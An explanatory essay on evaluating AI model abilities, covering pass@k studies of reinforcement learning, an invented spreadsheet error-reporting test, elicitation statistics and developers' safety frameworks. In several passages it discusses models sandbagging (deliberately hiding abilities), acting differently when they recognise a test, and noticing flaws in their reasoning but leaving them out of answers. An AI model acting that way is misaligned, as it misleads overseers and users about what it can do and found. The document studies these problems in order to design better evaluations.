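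Removing the evidence shows whether a subject can pass without it. Ünver, Garland and colleagues (2017), in *Sneaking a peek*, found that pigeons in a mirror task located hidden food by peripheral vision instead of by the mirror. Covering the mirror was therefore an important control in the 1981 experiment, as removing it was for vision-language models. With a written problem, the evaluator can delete a number that the solution depends on. A model that still gives the original answer has probably memorised it. This check cannot show whether help created an ability or revealed one, because the model needs the number in either case.

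### What does reinforcement learning add?

AI researchers have had a similar argument about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method that makes language models better at reasoning. It begins with a base model, which has learnt only to predict text. The model writes several solutions to a mathematics or programming problem, a program checks the answers, and the training makes correct solutions more likely and incorrect ones less likely. Nobody shows the model a solution, so it can learn only from its own attempts.

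Training with rewards can also create new abilities. Programs that learn games such as Go this way have discovered new strategies and surpassed the best human players. Researchers disagree about whether language models have gained new abilities in the same way or have only become more likely to use those they already had.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, approached this by giving each model many attempts at each problem. They used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, then

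pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model can score low with one attempt and high with many. The table shows this with invented figures for two problems.

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 2% | 80% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 1% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 1.5% | 40% |
| Average pass@256 | 96% | 50% |

With one attempt, the trained model does much better than the base model, but with 256, the base model almost always solves both problems and the trained model never solves B. On this measure, training has made the model much more reliable on A but has given it no new ability and has removed its ability to solve B.

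Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and questions about images, in models with up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models they were trained from overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On a set of problems called Minerva, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart within 128 attempts. The base models had no solved examples in the prompt, though they often wrote badly formatted or meaningless answers.

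The researchers also found that the base models were already reasonably likely to produce the solutions that the trained models wrote. They conclude that the trained models' abilities come from their base models and are limited by them. Their method can also detect new abilities. When they applied it to distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, they found that the range of problems the model could solve often expanded. This makes sense because the stronger model can supply solutions that the weaker one would never have found.

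### When one success in many is a guess

A model can get an answer right by luck, and with enough attempts it probably will. Answers in AIME, an American school mathematics competition that Yue and colleagues used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that guessed at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 16 random guesses would include the right answer 99% of the time. A high pass@k may therefore show only that the answers are easy to guess.

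Yue and colleagues checked whether rare successes were genuine by reading the reasoning behind them, on problems that a model got right in fewer than 5% of attempts. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were five of six for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and four of six for the trained model. Most of the rare successes were therefore genuine, although the AIME sample is tiny. Programming results give further support, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

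A model's successes may be genuine but too rare to count as an ability. If having an ability means succeeding reliably under some set of conditions, a base model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has the ability only when something can pick out its correct answers. In 500 attempts, it would produce about five correct solutions and 495 wrong ones. A user with an automatic checker could find a correct one, but other users may not be able to tell which are correct.

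Reliability matters even more in long tasks. If a task had ten steps, each as hard as problem A in the table, the trained model would complete all ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), and the base model about once in 10¹⁷ attempts (0.02¹⁰). Unless something checked each step, nobody would see the base model finish. So training that only makes existing skills more reliable could create the ability to do a long task, and pass@k on short problems would not show it.

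### The argument in 2026

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tries to explain why trained models fail at problems their base models could solve. It finds that the losses are concentrated among problems the base model rarely solves. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem and makes 16 attempts during training, there is an 85% chance that every attempt fails, leaving no correct answer to reinforce. In a study of 3,000 problems, ordinary training lost some of these rare solutions, but keeping the model close to its base version on the problems at risk preserved them.

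The trained model may not have lost the ability, though. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers less varied, so 256 attempts may amount to a few approaches repeated many times. An evaluator could fine-tune the trained model on solutions to one or two of the problems it no longer solves, then see whether it solves the others. If it did, reinforcement learning had probably hidden the ability instead of destroying it. An evaluator who tests only the trained model, with an ordinary prompt, could get a false negative.

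Researchers have not settled how much of the gain is new. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares several explanations by intervening on a base model as it works on hard competition problems, and attributes what training adds to "a few decisions the base model would not make". The gain would then be something between a new skill and a better use of old ones, but the comparison involves only one trained model. The 2025 results also come from models much smaller than today's best, and Yue and colleagues themselves expected that longer training and practice at multi-step tasks might produce new abilities.

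The limit may also come from how researchers choose the training problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that ordinary training gets stuck when no attempt succeeds, but argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems, can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base version. It counts an ability as new only if the trained model can solve problems that the base model could not solve in the same large number of attempts.

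Epstein and colleagues also trained their pigeons with a curriculum. They began with dots that stayed on the wall and only later flashed them briefly while the bird faced the mirror. If they had started with the final task, an untrained pigeon would hardly ever have turned round and pecked the right spot by chance, so it would have earned almost no food and learnt almost nothing.

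## How would a doll-cleaning test for an AI model be built?

Suppose a user gives an AI agent a spreadsheet of a charity's spending and asks for a short summary of its travel costs. Elsewhere in the sheet, three bills for staff training add up to £3,075, but the total beneath them reads £3,175. The agent summarises the travel costs correctly and doesn't mention the wrong total. It may have missed the error, or noticed it and seen no reason to bring it up. An evaluator could adapt the doll-cleaning test to find out which. The test described here, including its spreadsheets and results, is invented for illustration.

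The closest real experiment to this test used mathematics problems. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, wrote 1,200 problems with deliberate flaws and gave them to 15 models, with and without an instruction to check for errors. In a quarter of the problems, the flaw was a mistake in a worked solution, and the model then had to answer a different question on the same topic. These problems resemble the spreadsheet with the wrong total. The table shows how often five of the models reported the flaws across all the problems.

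| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 4% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | 69% |

So o4-mini could find most of the flaws but hardly ever reported one unprompted. Zeng, Feng and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Mis-prompt* that models handled errors poorly when not told to look for them.

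These results make it likely that many models that didn't mention the error could have found it. The results don't show why the models didn't mention it, because an instruction to check for errors tells a model, all at once, that there may be an error, that the user wants to hear about it, and that criticising the question is allowed. The tissue and the request in Munich raised the same difficulty.

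### Making and scoring the spreadsheets

The evaluator makes two versions of each spreadsheet, identical except for one total that is wrong in the second version. The wrong total must not affect the summary. If it did, correcting it would be part of the task, and a model that left it alone would have written a bad summary.

The arithmetic should be neither trivial nor too hard for the model, and the evaluator has to measure the difficulty separately. One way is to show the model the three bills with two possible totals and ask which is right, so that the model needs no initiative and has no other task.

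Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, explain why such a question is useful. They distinguish a task's difficulty from its demands, the challenges unrelated to the ability being measured. For example, larger numbers make a sum more difficult, while putting the sum into a story adds a demand. In their experiments, models did better when they could choose between answers than when they had to write one, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters or less training. A small model might therefore fail to point out the wrong total because reading a large table and writing a summary already takes all its capacity.

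The model passes if its final answer identifies the wrong total or gives the right one. A general warning that the figures may contain mistakes doesn't count. A simple rule like this is easier to apply consistently. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested whether 11 models would notice faulty requests for recommendations, such as a request for a book in large print when the data don't include print size. Three language models judged the answers, and people checked 500 of the answers. The people agreed with the judges 95% of the time on whether a model had detected the fault, but only 71% of the time on how well the model had handled it.

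If the model writes out its reasoning, the evaluator should score that separately, because a model can notice an error there and leave it out of the answer. Li and colleagues describe a problem in which a girl is said to use a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, which is 91 yards, but is also said to use 182 yards. DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly noted the contradiction in its reasoning, decided to ignore the fraction, and gave an answer that didn't mention the problem. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in 6,625 of 31,172 answers from seven models. Those 6,625 were 27% of the answers in which the model had noticed the fault in its reasoning.

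A record like this is the best evidence that a model detected an error and did not report it. If the error does not appear in the reasoning, the evaluator learns less, because a model's written reasoning can omit things that influence its answer.

### Separating the kinds of help

The revised test in Munich combined several kinds of help in a fixed order, but an evaluator can give a model each kind separately. The model starts every session with no memory of the last one, so the evaluator can also use the same spreadsheet under every condition.

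| Condition | What the evaluator adds |
|---|---|
| No help | An example: another spreadsheet, without errors, and a good summary of it |
| Demonstration | The same example, but with a wrong total that the summary points out and corrects |
| Remark | The ordinary example, and "This file contains an arithmetic error" |
| Request | The ordinary example, and "Please check the totals and report any that are wrong" |
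| Incentive | The ordinary example, and the promise of a bonus for excellent work |

The model gets an example in every condition, including the one without help, so that the demonstration condition differs from the others only by including a correction. The remark must not reveal where the error is. The incentive must not mention errors, because a bonus for each error found would also ask the model to look for errors.

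The kinds of help still overlap. A user who mentions an error presumably wants something done about it, and a user who asks the model to deal with errors implies that there may be some to find. Careful wording can reduce this overlap but not remove it.

Testing each kind of help alone would miss effects that appear only when several are combined. The request in Munich, for instance, may have worked only because the doll came first. A factorial design can detect such effects because it tests every combination. With four kinds of help, each present or absent, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Here are four of them, with invented pass rates.

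| | No request | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary example | 45% | 50% |
| Demonstration | 45% | 61% |

In this case, the demonstration has no effect by itself, the request alone adds only five points, and the two together add 16. The evaluator could conclude that the demonstration helps the model understand the request. An evaluator who had only compared using both with using neither, as in the Munich experiment, would have seen the 16-point gain without knowing what caused it.

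### Counting false alarms

A model that calls every total wrong would pass the test on every spreadsheet with an error. The clean versions would reveal this, because any error the model reports there is a false alarm. Chen and colleagues included such a check with 400 matched pairs of requests. The models reported a fault in 49% of the faulty requests and 0.55% of the sound ones, so they rarely criticised at random.

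But nobody had asked those models to look for faults, and help can change the false-alarm rate. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), five models worked with stored notes that emphasised rigour. All five claimed to find flaws in sound arguments far more often than without the notes, and they marked fully correct proofs too low. Asking a model to check the totals might also raise its false-alarm rate, so the model should see clean spreadsheets under all 16 combinations.

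In the control, the user says the spreadsheet contains an error when it doesn't. This is like asking a child whose face is clean to wipe it. A model that can check the totals should reply that it found nothing wrong, while one that just goes along with the user will name some total as the error.

Requiring the model to identify which total is wrong further protects against lucky guesses. If the spreadsheet has 12 totals, a model that picks one at random will pass only about 8% of the time. Li and colleagues also required the model to identify the actual flaw, so lucky guesses are unlikely to explain much of their effect. However, they used the correct versions of their problems to compare answer lengths, and none of their four measures counts false alarms.

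### What each explanation predicts

The next table shows how each kind of help should change the pass rate, depending on why the model was silent. The last column covers the separate question in which the model chooses between two totals.

| Why the model said nothing | Demonstration | Remark | Request | Incentive | Choosing the right total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It cannot find such errors | No change | No change, but more false alarms | No change, but more false alarms | No change | Near chance |
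| It does not know that they matter | Large rise | Some rise | Large rise | Little change | Good |
| It did not attend to those totals | Some rise | Large rise | Large rise | Little change | Good |
| It made little effort | Little change | Some rise | Some rise | Rise, if the incentive works | Good, unless the sums are long |
| It is withholding the ability | Probably no change | Probably no change | Probably no change | Probably no change | Near chance, or worse |

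Inability and withholding look almost the same. A score well below chance would be a sign of withholding, because a model has to know the right total to avoid it so consistently. But a careful model could avoid giving this sign by answering at random. The evaluator would need the methods used on sandbagging models, above all fine-tuning. The prediction that a withholding model's score would not change is also uncertain, since *The Elicitation Game* reports that prompting alone brought out multiple-choice ability in models trained to hide it.

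It is also hard to distinguish a model that doesn't know errors matter from one that didn't look at the totals. The request should help both. The demonstration should help the first model more, and the remark should help the second more, but each probably helps both to some extent. For example, a model that has just seen a corrected total may start checking totals.

The reasoning a model writes before its summary is better evidence of whether it noticed the error than its answer to a question afterwards. If that reasoning mentions the wrong total, the model had attended to it before writing the summary. A later answer can't establish this, because the spreadsheet is still part of the model's input. The model could check the figures only when asked, then answer as if it had already noticed the error.

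Lack of effort is difficult to test because the incentive may not increase effort. Belotti and colleagues found that a small bonus made almost no difference to the accuracy of recent models on short tasks. If the incentive makes no difference in this test either, the model may already have been making its full effort, or it may have been making less and the bonus didn't change that.

The evaluator could instead raise the model's reasoning setting, which makes it write more before it answers, but more reasoning doesn't necessarily mean better checking. Chen and colleagues divided each model's answers into ten groups by the length of the reasoning. The models detected the fault in 63% of final answers in the best group, where the reasoning was longer than average, and in 39% in the group with the longest reasoning. Hard cases could produce both long reasoning and failure. When the researchers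 controlled for the model, the type of fault and the length of the input, detection rose with reasoning length and then levelled off.

A model may also fail to mention the error for different reasons on different spreadsheets. If it cannot find the error in half of them and sees no reason to mention it in the rest, the request will make it mention the error moderately more often, a result that fits none of the rows well. The evaluator should therefore check the results for individual spreadsheets as well as the average.

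### Checking the late passes

Asendorpf and colleagues used imitation to check whether the delayed recognisers resembled the immediate ones. Someone evaluating a single model can make a similar comparison by sorting spreadsheets into groups, as the study did with children.

1. The model does each spreadsheet ten times without help and ten times with the request.
2. The evaluator calls a spreadsheet an immediate pass if the model reports the error in most of the runs without help. It is a late pass if the model reports the error in most of the runs with the request but in few of the others, and a failure if the model rarely reports it at all.
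3. In new sessions, the model chooses between the right and wrong totals for each spreadsheet.

If the late passes reflect real ability, the model should choose the right total about as often for them as for the immediate passes, and more often than for the failures. Choosing between two totals is a suitable check because a tendency to report errors just because the user asked for some doesn't help the model pick the right one.

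Ten runs are necessary because the model's answers vary by chance. Suppose the model reports a certain error half the time, whatever the prompt. With only one run of each kind, there would be a one in four chance that it missed the error without help and reported it after the request. That result would look like a late pass even though the request had no effect.

The evaluator also has to decide in advance how close the two rates must be to count as "about as often". Nine late passes, as in Munich, would be too few to tell whether they are that close. Suppose that out of 160 spreadsheets, 16% (about 25) are late passes and 72 are immediate passes. If the model chooses the right total 90% of the time in both groups, the estimated difference between them will be uncertain by about 14 percentage points in either direction. With 640 spreadsheets, the uncertainty falls to about seven points, enough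 to rule out a difference of ten.

This check shows whether the model was able to find the errors, but not whether it noticed them while writing the summary.

### How many spreadsheets are enough?

For a simple comparison between two conditions, the number of spreadsheets needed in each is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means that it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. The pass rates in Munich were 45.2% and 60.7% before rounding, so to detect the same difference the evaluator would need

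n = 7.85 × (0.248 + 0.239) / 0.155² ≈ 160

spreadsheets in each condition. A larger effect takes far fewer. About ten would be enough to detect a change like o4-mini's, from 4% to 74%.

These have to be 160 different spreadsheets. It would be easier to make 16 and run each one ten times, but runs on the same spreadsheet tend to turn out alike, because an error that is easy to spot in one run is easy to spot in the next. If m is the number of runs on each spreadsheet and ρ is the correlation between them, then

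effective number of trials = total trials / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With ten runs and a correlation of 0.5, the 160 trials give only about as much information as 29 independent ones. An evaluator who ignored this would be much too confident. Extra runs do help show how reliably the model handles a particular spreadsheet, so the check on late passes uses them.

The analysis therefore has to group runs by spreadsheet. In one analysis, Chen and colleagues similarly grouped the 11 models' answers to the same request when calculating uncertainty. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published HiBayES, a method listed on its *Science of Evaluations* page. It uses hierarchical models, which can separate variation between tasks from variation between runs on one task.

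An evaluator who uses the same spreadsheets in both conditions may need fewer of them, because they can compare the two results for each spreadsheet. If the request turns 20% of the spreadsheets from failures into passes and 5% from passes into failures, about 80 spreadsheets would be enough. But nobody knows beforehand how many results will change, so 160 is safer.

Testing whether the request works better after a demonstration takes about twice as many spreadsheets for an effect of the same size, because the evaluator has to compare two differences, each with its own uncertainty. Comparing each of the four kinds of help with no help also raises the risk of a false positive. If the comparisons were independent, at least one would appear significant about 19% of the time even if no help worked. To reduce this risk, the evaluator can use a stricter threshold or name the most important comparison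 in advance.

With 160 spreadsheets in two versions and 16 combinations of help, the model would do 5,120 sessions, but the results would describe only that model. In Munich, 98 children each had one face to clean, so the results were about toddlers rather than one child. To learn about models in general, an evaluator would have to test many of them, preferably from different developers.

### Deciding the rules beforehand

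An evaluator who tries many prompts and reports only the best result will overstate what the help achieved. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* therefore tells researchers to establish a baseline, choose a specific type of analysis and run a pilot study. It also asks them to report negative results so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. AISI is mainly concerned about underestimating models, and cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power.

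The spreadsheet test uses 16 combinations of help to find out which kind made the difference. An evaluator who needs to know only whether the model can find errors could combine every kind of help that might raise the score and skip most of the other combinations.

More detailed guidance comes from a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends dividing the test material into three sets with no overlap:

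- two to five items to explore by hand
- 70 to 80% of the items for adjusting the prompts and settings
- 20 to 30% for the final test, which the evaluator should not look at before then

If the final 160 spreadsheets were 20 to 30% of the total, the evaluator would need about 530 to 800 in all. But NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the sets matters more. Sixty spreadsheets would probably be plenty for finding wording that the model understands and sums of suitable difficulty.

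NAAIMES also advises evaluators to read transcripts, especially of failures, and to check automatic scoring against human judgement, but its guidance excludes tests of agents and tests of how models tend to behave. The spreadsheet test is partly both. An agent might fail to open the right sheet, so the evaluator would have to confirm from the log that the wrong total was in the agent's input, just as an experimenter would make sure that a child has looked in the mirror.

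Even with some spreadsheets set aside, the evaluator can still choose a convenient explanation after seeing the results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that experiments on behaviour often lack the safeguards of ordinary machine-learning tests, because there is no test set to hold out "when the experiment is the evaluation". It is better to write down the table of predictions first, with numbers in place of "some rise" and "large rise". An evaluator who has predicted that indifference would produce a rise of at least 15 points after the demonstration cannot later count a three-point rise as evidence of indifference.

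### Giving people the same test

It would also help to know how often people mention an unrelated error. If most human assistants would ignore it, a model's silence needs no special explanation. This comparison is valid only if people and models take the test under comparable conditions.

Millière and Rathkopf (2026) argue in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that researchers are too quick to conclude that a model lacks an ability when it fails a test. One of their examples is an animal that fails the mirror test for lack of motivation. For models, they list three other kinds of obstacle: extra demands in the task, too little computation before the answer, and one process inside the model interfering with another. In the spreadsheet test, these could be a badly formatted table, a limit on how much the model may write, and a memorised sum that overrides a correct calculation.

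In one case, matching the conditions reversed the conclusion. Earlier researchers had found that people were better than language models at choosing a singular or plural verb in sentences with several nested clauses. Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, noticed that the people had received instructions, 40 practice trials and feedback after every answer, while the models had received none of these. When he put two simpler example sentences in the prompt, a model called Chinchilla made fewer errors than people did in every condition. With eight examples, its error rate was below 10% in every condition.

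Lampinen suggests that without examples a model may not be "motivated" to answer carefully, because it has learnt to continue all kinds of text, including hurried forum comments full of mistakes. This applies less to current models, which developers train to follow instructions. His comparison is also imperfect, since the people were tested in Italian and the model in English. Still, the two example sentences can hardly have taught Chinchilla grammar, so the original comparison had underestimated the model's ability.

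In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, and fitting the task to each. People in the spreadsheet test should therefore see the same plain table as the model, without coloured cells that draw attention to the totals. Both or neither should have a calculator, and both should get the same example and wording.

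A fairer test can strengthen the evidence that two minds differ. Firestone describes a chimpanzee called Nim, whose teachers used sign language in case chimpanzees fail to speak only because their throats are unsuited to speech. Nim learnt some signs but never mastered the grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees and humans really do differ in their capacity for language.

The tests for people and the model cannot be matched in every way. Someone who has been asked to look for errors will probably look for them in the next spreadsheet, so each person can take part in only one condition, as each toddler did. If each person did one spreadsheet, the evaluator would need about 160 people per condition. People also know they are in a study and may be more careful than they are at work. A model may likewise behave differently if something in its input suggests a test, and NAAIMES warns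 that it may do so without mentioning any suspicion. A single glaring error in an otherwise perfect spreadsheet could suggest a test, so the evaluator should use the kinds of errors found in real accounts.

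## How much does a failed test count against an ability?

In the spreadsheet test, a model that can find an error may still not mention it. A test's miss rate is the share of subjects with the ability who fail the test. If the miss rate is close to zero, a failure nearly proves that the subject lacks the ability, but if the rate is 50%, a failure only halves the odds that the subject has it.

### What the 1996 figures imply

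Bayes' rule combines the miss rate with the prior probability, which is how likely the subject was to have the ability before anyone tested it:

P(ability, given a failure) = (prior × miss rate) / [prior × miss rate + (1 − prior) × (1 − false-positive rate)]

Suppose that the revised test in Munich identified every child who recognised itself and no others. Then 60.7% of the children had the ability. The classic test found 45.2%, or about three-quarters of them, so its miss rate was about 25.5%. If it gave no false positives either, then

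P = (0.607 × 0.255) / (0.607 × 0.255 + 0.393 × 1) ≈ 0.28

Failing the classic test therefore lowered the chance that a child could recognise itself in the mirror from 61% to 28%. Failure is evidence against the ability, but treating it as proof would misclassify more than one in four of the children who failed.

The calculation also assumes that the same share of children in each group had the ability, although the researchers did not assign children to the groups at random. The table shows how the answer changes if one of the assumptions is wrong.

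| Assumption | Chance that a child who failed has the ability |
|---|---|
| As above | 28% |
| Five of the nine delayed recognisers were only obeying the adult | 12% |
| The revised test missed some children too, and 70% really had the ability | 45% |
| One in ten children without the ability passed the classic test by accident | 35% |
| The true gap between the tests was 35 points, the top of the confidence interval | 64% |
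| There was no true gap | 0% |

The 28% figure is a worked example and not a reliable estimate, because the experiment was too small to measure the miss rate precisely.

The prior probability that a child has the ability matters as much as the test's miss rate. If 95% of three-year-olds could recognise themselves and the classic test missed a quarter of them, 83% of those who failed would have the ability. If only 5% of one-year-olds could, and the miss rate were the same, about 1% of those who failed would have it. A failure is therefore weak evidence that a three-year-old lacks the ability, and it adds little for a one-year-old, who was already unlikely to have it.

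For an AI model, the prior might come from what similar models can do. The next table assumes no false positives.

| Miss rate | Prior 10% | Prior 50% | Prior 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 5% | 31% |
| 25% | 3% | 20% | 69% |
| 50% | 5% | 33% | 82% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% | 89% |

An evaluator who tests a model that very probably has an ability needs an extremely good test before a failure should change anyone's mind.

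### Why repeating the test may not help

A child who doesn't mind having a dirty face today will probably not mind tomorrow, so a repeated failure is weaker evidence than an independent one would be. If the failures were independent, a second would reduce the child's 28% chance of having the ability to 9%, and a third would reduce it to under 3%.

In the 1993 study, far fewer children passed the retest than the simple calculation predicts. If 28% of the 53 children who retook the classic test recognised themselves, and each of those had an independent 75% chance of passing, about 11 should have passed, but only three did. The same children may have failed again for the same reason, or fewer of them may have had the ability to begin with. The retest cannot distinguish between these explanations, because both predict few passes.

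Suppose that 20% of the children who recognise themselves never bother with a mark, and that the others fail only 7% of the time, by accident. The overall miss rate is still about 25%. But the chance that a child recognises itself never falls below about 24%, however many times it fails, because repeating the test can rule out accidental failures but not a lack of interest in the mark.

The same is true of AI models. Repeated attempts can reveal an ability that a model shows only occasionally, but they don't help if the model refuses the request every time. The evaluator learns more by changing the conditions to remove a particular cause of failure, as the experimenter in Munich did with the tissue.

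### How hard must a developer try?

In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. They may also show compliance in other ways, and the European Commission was due to start enforcing the underlying rules on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

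*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires developers who sign it to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation when they assess severe risks. They must minimise both under-elicitation, which leaves some of a model's ability unused, and deception by the model, such as sandbagging. Suggested methods include more computing time, better tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering. Developers must also match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model, and test it with the kind of tools it will have in ordinary use.

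Under the code, evaluators should also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to its internal activity and written reasoning. They need enough engineering help to find software bugs and refusals that might artificially lower the scores. The code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly commits the company to approximating the full ability that an adversary could extract from a model. Its evaluators use the strongest settings, the best available scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and organises its work) and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. They may also fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release its weights.

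Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company less specifically to "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations". It acknowledges that outsiders may put much more effort into eliciting abilities than Google puts into assessing risk, so Google's evaluations must be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where Google doesn't expect others to try harder than it does. There, Google can also look at how much its models are speeding up its own research. This is a good check because the company already has a strong motive to get the best work out of its models.

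The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has no specific rule on elicitation. Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models, found provisions on capability elicitation in seven companies' policies and on accountability in twelve.

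When testing for misuse, it is sensible for evaluators to try as hard as likely misusers would to bring out an ability. If nobody outside the company can get a model to design a weapon, that ability adds little to the danger from outsiders. But this is a poor standard for sandbagging, because a model might use an ability that no outsider can bring out. In the auditing game, Cedar still had what it was hiding, even though someone who could only send prompts could not have recovered it. To test for sandbagging, evaluators need to try harder than any user could, and to fine-tune the model on correct answers where they can get them.

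OpenAI partly covers this case. If a model can sandbag and tends to do so, OpenAI says it will either find an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or rely on a conservative upper bound for what the model would score if it were trying. The second option is difficult because the model's own results don't provide an upper bound. Evaluators could assume that the model is as capable as the best comparable model, but a new model may be better than every earlier one.

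### How much room to leave for a missed ability

Developers can also allow for underestimated abilities by leaving a margin between the score at which they act and the score that indicates danger. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when its true ability would earn 70% on a test, and the developer acts when any model scores 50%. This margin protects against elicitation that falls short by up to 20 points. It would not catch a dangerous model that sandbags and scores 10%, so a margin works best for abilities that a model shows in part.

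Google sets alert thresholds of this kind to warn it when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. It may adjust the thresholds or test more often if progress makes the safety buffer too small. The EU code likewise requires an "appropriate" safety margin but doesn't give a figure. The margin must account for under-elicitation, as well as improvements after the assessment and safeguards that fail.

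Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, mentioned using 1% of computing power for elicitation and leaving a sixfold buffer. In October 2024, the company replaced both figures with general requirements to match the efforts of potential adversaries and to estimate informally how further research might improve the model. It said the science of evaluations was not mature enough to say precisely how large the buffer should be. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still allowed it to release a model under its ordinary safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The 2026 version relies on published arguments about the overall level of risk.

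Anthropic was right that nobody could justify the number six. But a rough number has the advantage that an outsider can check whether a company kept to it, whereas an outsider who disagrees about what counts as "sufficiently far away" can only argue.

OpenAI rightly treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people keep finding better methods after the model's release. Even so, if a model stays below the chosen levels on the automated tests, OpenAI's internal advisory group may conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability and recommend no further action. Google also deems a model's risk acceptable if its assessment finds that the model has reached none of the listed levels. Both companies can investigate further, but a false negative in the first tests could make them think they don't need to.

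Disclosure gives outsiders a chance to find such errors. Under the EU code, a developer must tell the Commission's AI Office how it elicited the model's abilities and under what foreseeable conditions its case for release would no longer hold. It must also supply at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. Five samples would include at least one refusal 88% of the time if refusals caused 35% of the results, but only 23% of the time if they caused 5%. The AI Office would therefore be wise to use its right to ask for more.

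Public reporting was already uneven when the code appeared. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers had disclosed with the code's requirements. It records practices such as flexible limits on the length of a model's work in cybersecurity tests and, in tests about weapons, counting a success if any of five attempts is correct. Such details help a reader judge how much a low score means.

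### How Anthropic argued that an ability was absent

The September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 contains two arguments that a model lacks a dangerous ability. One is about developing new chemical and biological weapons. A model meets Anthropic's threshold if it can substitute for the experts this work now requires, of whom there might be only a few hundred in the world. With such a model, a well-funded team could design and deploy a weapon with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

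After the helpful-only tests and the experts' trials, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its models were below this threshold, but it kept its biological safeguards in place.

Keeping the safeguards makes the conclusion easier to accept, because even if it is a false negative, they still block most people who would misuse the ability. The argument is weaker as evidence that the model lacks the ability, because refusals may have lowered some scores. A reader also cannot apply Bayes' rule to a phrase such as "some uncertainty". It could mean a 5% or a 30% chance that the model had the ability, and these might justify different decisions.

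The other argument is about automating AI research. One way a model could reach this threshold is by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic judged that its models were well below the level of human researchers, and reports that METR's external tests were consistent with this. The margin appears larger here, and testing by a second team makes it less likely that one group's prompts or software caused the failures. But both teams could still miss an ability that a model has. If each missed such abilities 20% of the time for unrelated reasons, both would miss the same one only 4% of the time. If something in the model caused both teams to miss them, that figure could be close to 20%.

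In the card, Anthropic also raises its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, from "very low" to "low". It attributes the increase to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the month before, sets out the wider argument about misaligned models. It first argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that is, the ability to do much harm unnoticed. It then argues separately that severe misalignment is unlikely and that Anthropic's precautions would probably prevent much of the harm. This is better than relying on failed tests alone, because an ability the tests missed would not by itself defeat the whole argument.

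Among the limitations Anthropic lists are that its models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise evaluations more often, than it believes. Either would make a failed test weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability. A model that could tell when Anthropic was testing it could also behave well in the misalignment tests, so the separate arguments about ability and misalignment could fail together.

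### When a developer cannot rule an ability out

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by acting as if the model has the ability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family, including the cheapest, as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. OpenAI then has to defend its safeguards, but it doesn't have to prove that a small model lacks the ability. It does claim that none of the three reached its threshold for AI self-improvement, so a false negative would still matter there.

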